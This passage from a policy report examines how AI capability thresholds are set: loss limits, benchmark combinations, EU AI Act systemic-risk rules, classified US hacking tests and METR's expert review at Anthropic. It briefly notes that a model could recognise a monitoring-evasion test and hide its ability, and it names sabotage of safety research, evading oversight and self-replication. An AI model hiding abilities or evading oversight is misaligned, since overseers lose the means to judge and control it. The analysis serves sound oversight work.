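That is also its main weakness as a limit, because models gain many of their abilities in the later stage. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. OpenAI's models differed even more:

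| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could change their loss by arranging the training or the test text differently. A limit on loss would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at different companies but not the loss values.

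Kaplan therefore proposes to combine measurements of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share the data with OpenAI and others. The combination would be harder to satisfy by shifting effort from one kind of training to another, but each measurement still has problems. Overall capability is measured with benchmarks that saturate, and a model that can evade monitoring might also recognise the test and hide that ability. Estimates of research speed depend largely on data that only the company has.

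An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, includes measures of how much research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In it, Anthropic also promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of internal risk teams. But according to Bot Mutiny, during METR's review Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety.

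### Benchmarks in EU law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main criterion is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 calls for judging these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but the Act does not name a benchmark or set a passing score.

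Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level. Annex XIII lists benchmark results among the criteria for doing so, along with the model's size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, and number of users.

Computing power is a convenient measure for a regulator because a company can estimate it before training ends, and refusals or poor elicitation can't lower it as they can a benchmark score. But it is only a rough guide to ability, since better methods and data can produce a stronger model with the same computing power. Benchmarks can help the Commission find capable models trained with less computing power, though they are less useful for this once they saturate.

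A company whose model exceeds the computing limit can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Weak benchmark results would help its case, so the company has little incentive to get the best performance out of the model.

Article 55 requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that their model has not reached. The Code leaves companies to propose where these thresholds should be. Signatories also agree to draw out a model's abilities as well as realistic attackers could, and to use independent evaluators except in certain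 cases.

Existing benchmarks cover only some of the risks these rules address. Caban describes a study that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the EU's list of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate, 31.2% concerned reliable performance, and about 7% concerned everything else. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are the abilities most closely linked to losing control of AI.

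Caban's claim that these abilities have no coverage in "the entire public benchmark corpus" seems too strong. RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Apollo Research's forecasts, tests research engineering in machine learning, a large part of AI development. AISI also tests whether models sabotage safety research. These are long tasks for agents, which a collection of questions can easily leave out. The study is still a good reason not to judge a company's safety evidence by its volume, since the company could report scores on thousands of questions without testing for loss of control.

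The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has also reviewed the problems with AI evaluation. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, its review raises concerns about construct validity, incentives and gaming. Legal consequences could worsen the problems with incentives and gaming, because a score near a threshold would affect a company's legal duties as well as its reputation.

### US standards and saturated hacking tests

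Much of the US guidance on testing AI is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, recommends that organisations show that a system is valid and reliable and document where their results may not apply, but it does not set a passing score.

The government has also planned classified benchmarking for the most advanced models. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set it up. By July, models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had outgrown many of the older public hacking tests, which consist of scripted challenges or searches for known bugs. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those tests "useless".

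Slater's company sells AI-based security testing, so he has a commercial reason to stress how capable its agents are. Harder tests also existed, such as AISI's simulated attack on a company, which Mythos Preview usually failed to finish. But nearly every leading model would cross a threshold tied to one of the older tests, so the score could no longer show which of them needed the strongest safeguards.

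Classifying the tests would keep the tasks out of training data and away from attackers. It would also make errors harder for outsiders to find, as secrecy did with FrontierMath. An error in a hacking test could lead the government to restrict a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one.

### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

The best argument for a fixed number is that a company can choose it before knowing what it will have to give up to comply. Once a model is finished and a competitor is about to release its own, managers have a strong incentive to decide that the evidence is unclear. A fixed number also lets outsiders check the company's claims. METR could challenge the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic's policy had named that factor.

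But the difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter in practice when the uncertainty is so much larger. A precise threshold can encourage a company to argue about which side a model is on, or to choose the analysis that gives the convenient answer. A number can also become obsolete within months, as the hacking tests show.

Experts with access to a company can consider evidence that no benchmark captures. METR's team held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on training, computing power and the use of AI. This evidence helped the team distinguish faster progress from higher spending on computing power, which is impossible from a benchmark score alone. It also let the team conclude that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

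The public then has to trust the experts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers progress faster. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

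A numerical threshold is therefore more useful for deciding when outsiders must investigate than for deciding whether a model is safe. It should be low enough to trigger the investigation while there is still time to act, and the company should not be able to raise it during the review. The reviewers also need the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion. METR could not publish all its evidence, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.
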